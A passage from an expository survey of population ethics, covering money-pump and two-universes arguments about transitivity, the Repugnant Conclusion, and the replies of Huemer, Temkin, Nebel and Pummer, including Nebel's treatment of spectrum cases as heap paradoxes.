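Huemer argues that since every exchange was rational given your judgements, at least one of them must be wrong. The pump doesn't show which judgement that is. A defender of the trade would refuse the last exchange and accept the Repugnant Conclusion, while someone who believes in a stopping point would refuse an earlier one. You could also keep all your judgements and decline to trade because you can see where the series leads. This protects your money, but at some point you have to turn down an exchange you believe would make the world better. Pummer accepts transitivity but doubts that arguments of this kind support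 it.

A weaker denial of transitivity avoids the money pump. Someone could hold that all ninety steps are improvements but that the first and last populations are incommensurable, so they would have no reason to pay to get the first one back. Nebel cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that money pumps are impossible if and only if no circle of options, each at least as good as the next, includes one that is strictly better than the next. This view is enough to reject the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that the last population is better. But anyone who holds it must give up the judgement that most people start with, that the last population is worse.

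### Two universes

Huemer's argument from combining outcomes involves no trading. He imagines a hundred pains, from a year of horrific torture to 2^99 years of barely noticeable discomfort, and compares all the odd-numbered ones with all the even-numbered ones. The same argument works for populations. If we number the populations in the standard sequence by the steps taken and leave out the last one, 0 to 89 remain. One universe could have 45 distant galaxies, each with one of the even-numbered populations, and another could have 45 with the odd-numbered ones.

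1. Pair 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 88 with 89. If every step is an improvement, the odd-numbered population is better in each pair, so the odd universe seems better.
2. Now pair 2 with 1, 4 with 3, and so on up to 88 with 87, which leaves 0 to pair with 89. The even-numbered population is better in each of the first 44 pairs because it comes one step later. It is also better in the last pair, if ten billion people at level 100 are better than 10^99 people at 1.04. So the even universe seems better.

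The two universes can't each be better than the other, and Temkin agrees that no two outcomes can be. Huemer concludes that the mistake is judging population 89 to be worse than population 0. If population 89 is better, the pairs in the second comparison no longer all favour the same universe, and the contradiction disappears. On this view, every trade is worthwhile and the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Rejecting one of the steps would also remove the contradiction.

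The argument also assumes that if we replace every part of a world with something better, the world as a whole gets better. One of Temkin's cases casts doubt on this. Suppose we can either let one person suffer for 1,000 days or spread the pain so that each of 1,010 people suffers for one day. Spreading it seems better. But if we face the same choice for 1,000 of these people in turn and always spread the pain, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days. If we had never spread it, only 1,000 of them would have suffered that long. Temkin uses the case to argue against transitivity. Huemer thinks it shows that each act of spreading made things slightly worse, since it added ten days of pain.

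Separability implies that replacing the population of a single galaxy with a better one improves the universe, whatever is in the other galaxies. But concluding that 45 such replacements together are an improvement requires transitivity, which Temkin doubts. So separability alone can't support Huemer's assumption about parts and wholes, and the assumption has to be plausible by itself. Most people will find it plausible, and will think that rejecting it makes "better" harder to understand.

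### Which population should we choose?

Handfield starts from a simple picture of rational choice, in which we work out which options are better and choose accordingly. He thinks that denying transitivity very probably leads to scepticism about practical reason. In a circle of 91 populations, whichever one we choose, another is better.

Temkin shows how much ordinary reasoning depends on transitivity. Someone choosing between seven cars might compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on, finding the best car in six comparisons. This works only if a discarded car can't be better than the eventual winner. In the circle of populations, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. The last population wins if we start with the first and work through the sequence, but the first wins if we set it aside and compare it only with the winner among the others.

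Horta objected that rejecting transitivity therefore doesn't solve the problem raised by these sequences and may make it harder to solve. Temkin largely agrees, but replies that this doesn't show that transitivity is true, and that some questions about what to choose may not have the kind of answer we hoped for. He compares this to the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose which of her two children the Nazis will spare. Some philosophers think that she acts wrongly whichever child she saves, but that she still has strong reasons not to let both die.

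The comparison shows that Temkin can believe in moral reasons without believing in a single ranking. But Sophie's situation is tragic because of what the Nazis did. It is much stranger that someone who could create any one of 91 good populations cannot avoid making things go worse than they could have.

Rachels suggests that even if "better than" isn't transitive, we can still compare many populations much as someone who always maximised the good would. On a theory he developed later, one outcome contains better experiences than another if it would be better for a single person to have all the experiences in the first than all those in the second. But the theory can't settle what to choose when the comparisons form a circle. According to *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology*, there are several possible answers to the question of which option in such a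 sequence is best overall, and they are available whether or not we accept transitivity. If so, denying transitivity doesn't help us choose.

### Worlds that are neither good nor bad

Nebel considers a fallback for people who deny transitivity, whom he calls cyclists. They might say that even if they can't tell which good outcome to choose, they can at least prefer good outcomes to bad ones. Nebel argues that the circle undermines this too. His argument doesn't assume transitivity, only the principle that anything better than a good thing is also good.

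Nebel's case begins with a life containing three years of ecstasy and one year of agony, which he supposes is neither good nor bad overall. Each later life has the same year of agony and twice as much pleasure as the one before, at slightly lower intensity. We can do the same with populations by adding the same group of suffering people, on a distant planet, to every world in the standard sequence. Suppose the group is just large enough to make the first world neither good nor bad.

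1. After two steps, a hundred times as many people have excellent lives and there is no more suffering than before, so that world is good.
2. Each later world is better than the one before it, so each of them is good, including the last.
3. The first world is better than the last, so the first world is good as well.

But we stipulated that it wasn't. Cyclists must therefore reject the principle or say that no world in the sequence is good or bad. Temkin suggests how they might reject it with a sequence of heads like Hedden's, in which each head has more hairs than the one before but they are spread less evenly. He thinks each head may be hairier than the one before, even though the last no longer counts as hairy. Nebel doubts this. If a bald spot stops a head from being hairy however many hairs it has, he can't see why the extra hairs should still make it hairier than a hairy head. In the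 case of goodness, we would also have to want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second. Nebel thinks nobody could have all three attitudes at once.

Cyclists might instead say that things are good or better only from some point of view, and that this point of view shifts as we move along the sequence. But the same circle appears if we judge all the worlds from one neutral point of view, such as that of someone deciding which of them to create.

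### A heap of pleasures and pains

Nebel concludes that at least one of the judgements in the circle is false, and tentatively suggests that these sequences are versions of the heap paradox. His clearest case starts with a life containing three years of ecstasy and 2^25 years (about 34 million) of mild discomfort. Each change makes the pleasure last twice as long but slightly less intense, and the pain last half as long but slightly more intense. No single change seems able to turn a life that isn't bad into a bad one. But the final life, with about 100 million years of mild pleasure and a year of agony, seems bad to many people.

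This has the same form as the argument that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Nebel compares "bad" with "healthy", which also depends on several things. Slightly higher blood sugar shouldn't make a healthy person unhealthy if their blood pressure improves greatly. After enough such exchanges, though, their blood sugar will be dangerously high, and perfect blood pressure won't make up for it.

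If this is right, the claim that every trade is worthwhile has the same flaw as the claim about the single grain. Nebel thinks incommensurability can't take the place of vagueness here, because a life that isn't bad is always better than a comparable life that is. If the final life is bad, and none of the others is better than the one after it, they must all be bad. Someone who accepts a neutral range could reject Nebel's reason, since on that view a life can be neither good nor bad without being better than every bad life. Nebel doesn't rule out that enough mild discomfort is worse than any agony, but he finds it hard to accept.

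### The same trouble without transitivity

Pummer's 2017 paper also leaves out "good" and "bad". Suppose extra people can always make up for a 5% loss of welfare, so for any population at level 60, some larger population at 57 is better. Pummer thinks it would be very odd if numbers could make up for this loss when we compare the two populations directly, but not when we compare each with a third. So if some number of people at 60 is better than ten billion people at 100, some number at 57 should be too.

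This is the second premise of Thomas's argument about "super" levels. Thomas derived it from the trading principle and transitivity, but Pummer supports it directly, on the grounds that like cases should be treated alike. The argument then reaches the Repugnant Conclusion without transitivity, because every comparison is with the same ten billion people.

Temkin can reply that the cases aren't alike, because once quality of life has fallen far enough below the first population's, the Second Standard View applies to the comparison. Pummer answers that Temkin takes the Essentially Comparative View seriously but still finds transitivity plausible when he considers it by itself, and that he should find this weaker principle plausible in the same way.

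The reply also removes much of what made Temkin's view attractive. If some number of people at 95 is better than the first population and no number at 0.99 is, there must be a last level in the sequence at which some number of people is better than the first population, even if its location is vague. Suppose it is 20.4. Then 10^41 people at 20.4 might be better than the original ten billion, and 10^42 people at 19.4 would be better than the 10^41, but no number of people at 19.4 would be better than the original ten billion. So although every step is an improvement, a one-point loss still makes a difference that no increase in numbers can make up for, now in the comparison with the first population rather than between neighbours.

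Pummer concludes that the sequence of pains gives us at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, which is outweighed by our strong reason to accept it. He agrees that his version is a heap argument, but is less sure than Nebel that we should treat it like other heap arguments. Nobody who understands the word "bald" could accept that a man with one hair isn't bald. But many people who understand "worse" believe that enough years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture, so in this case it might be right to accept the conclusion.
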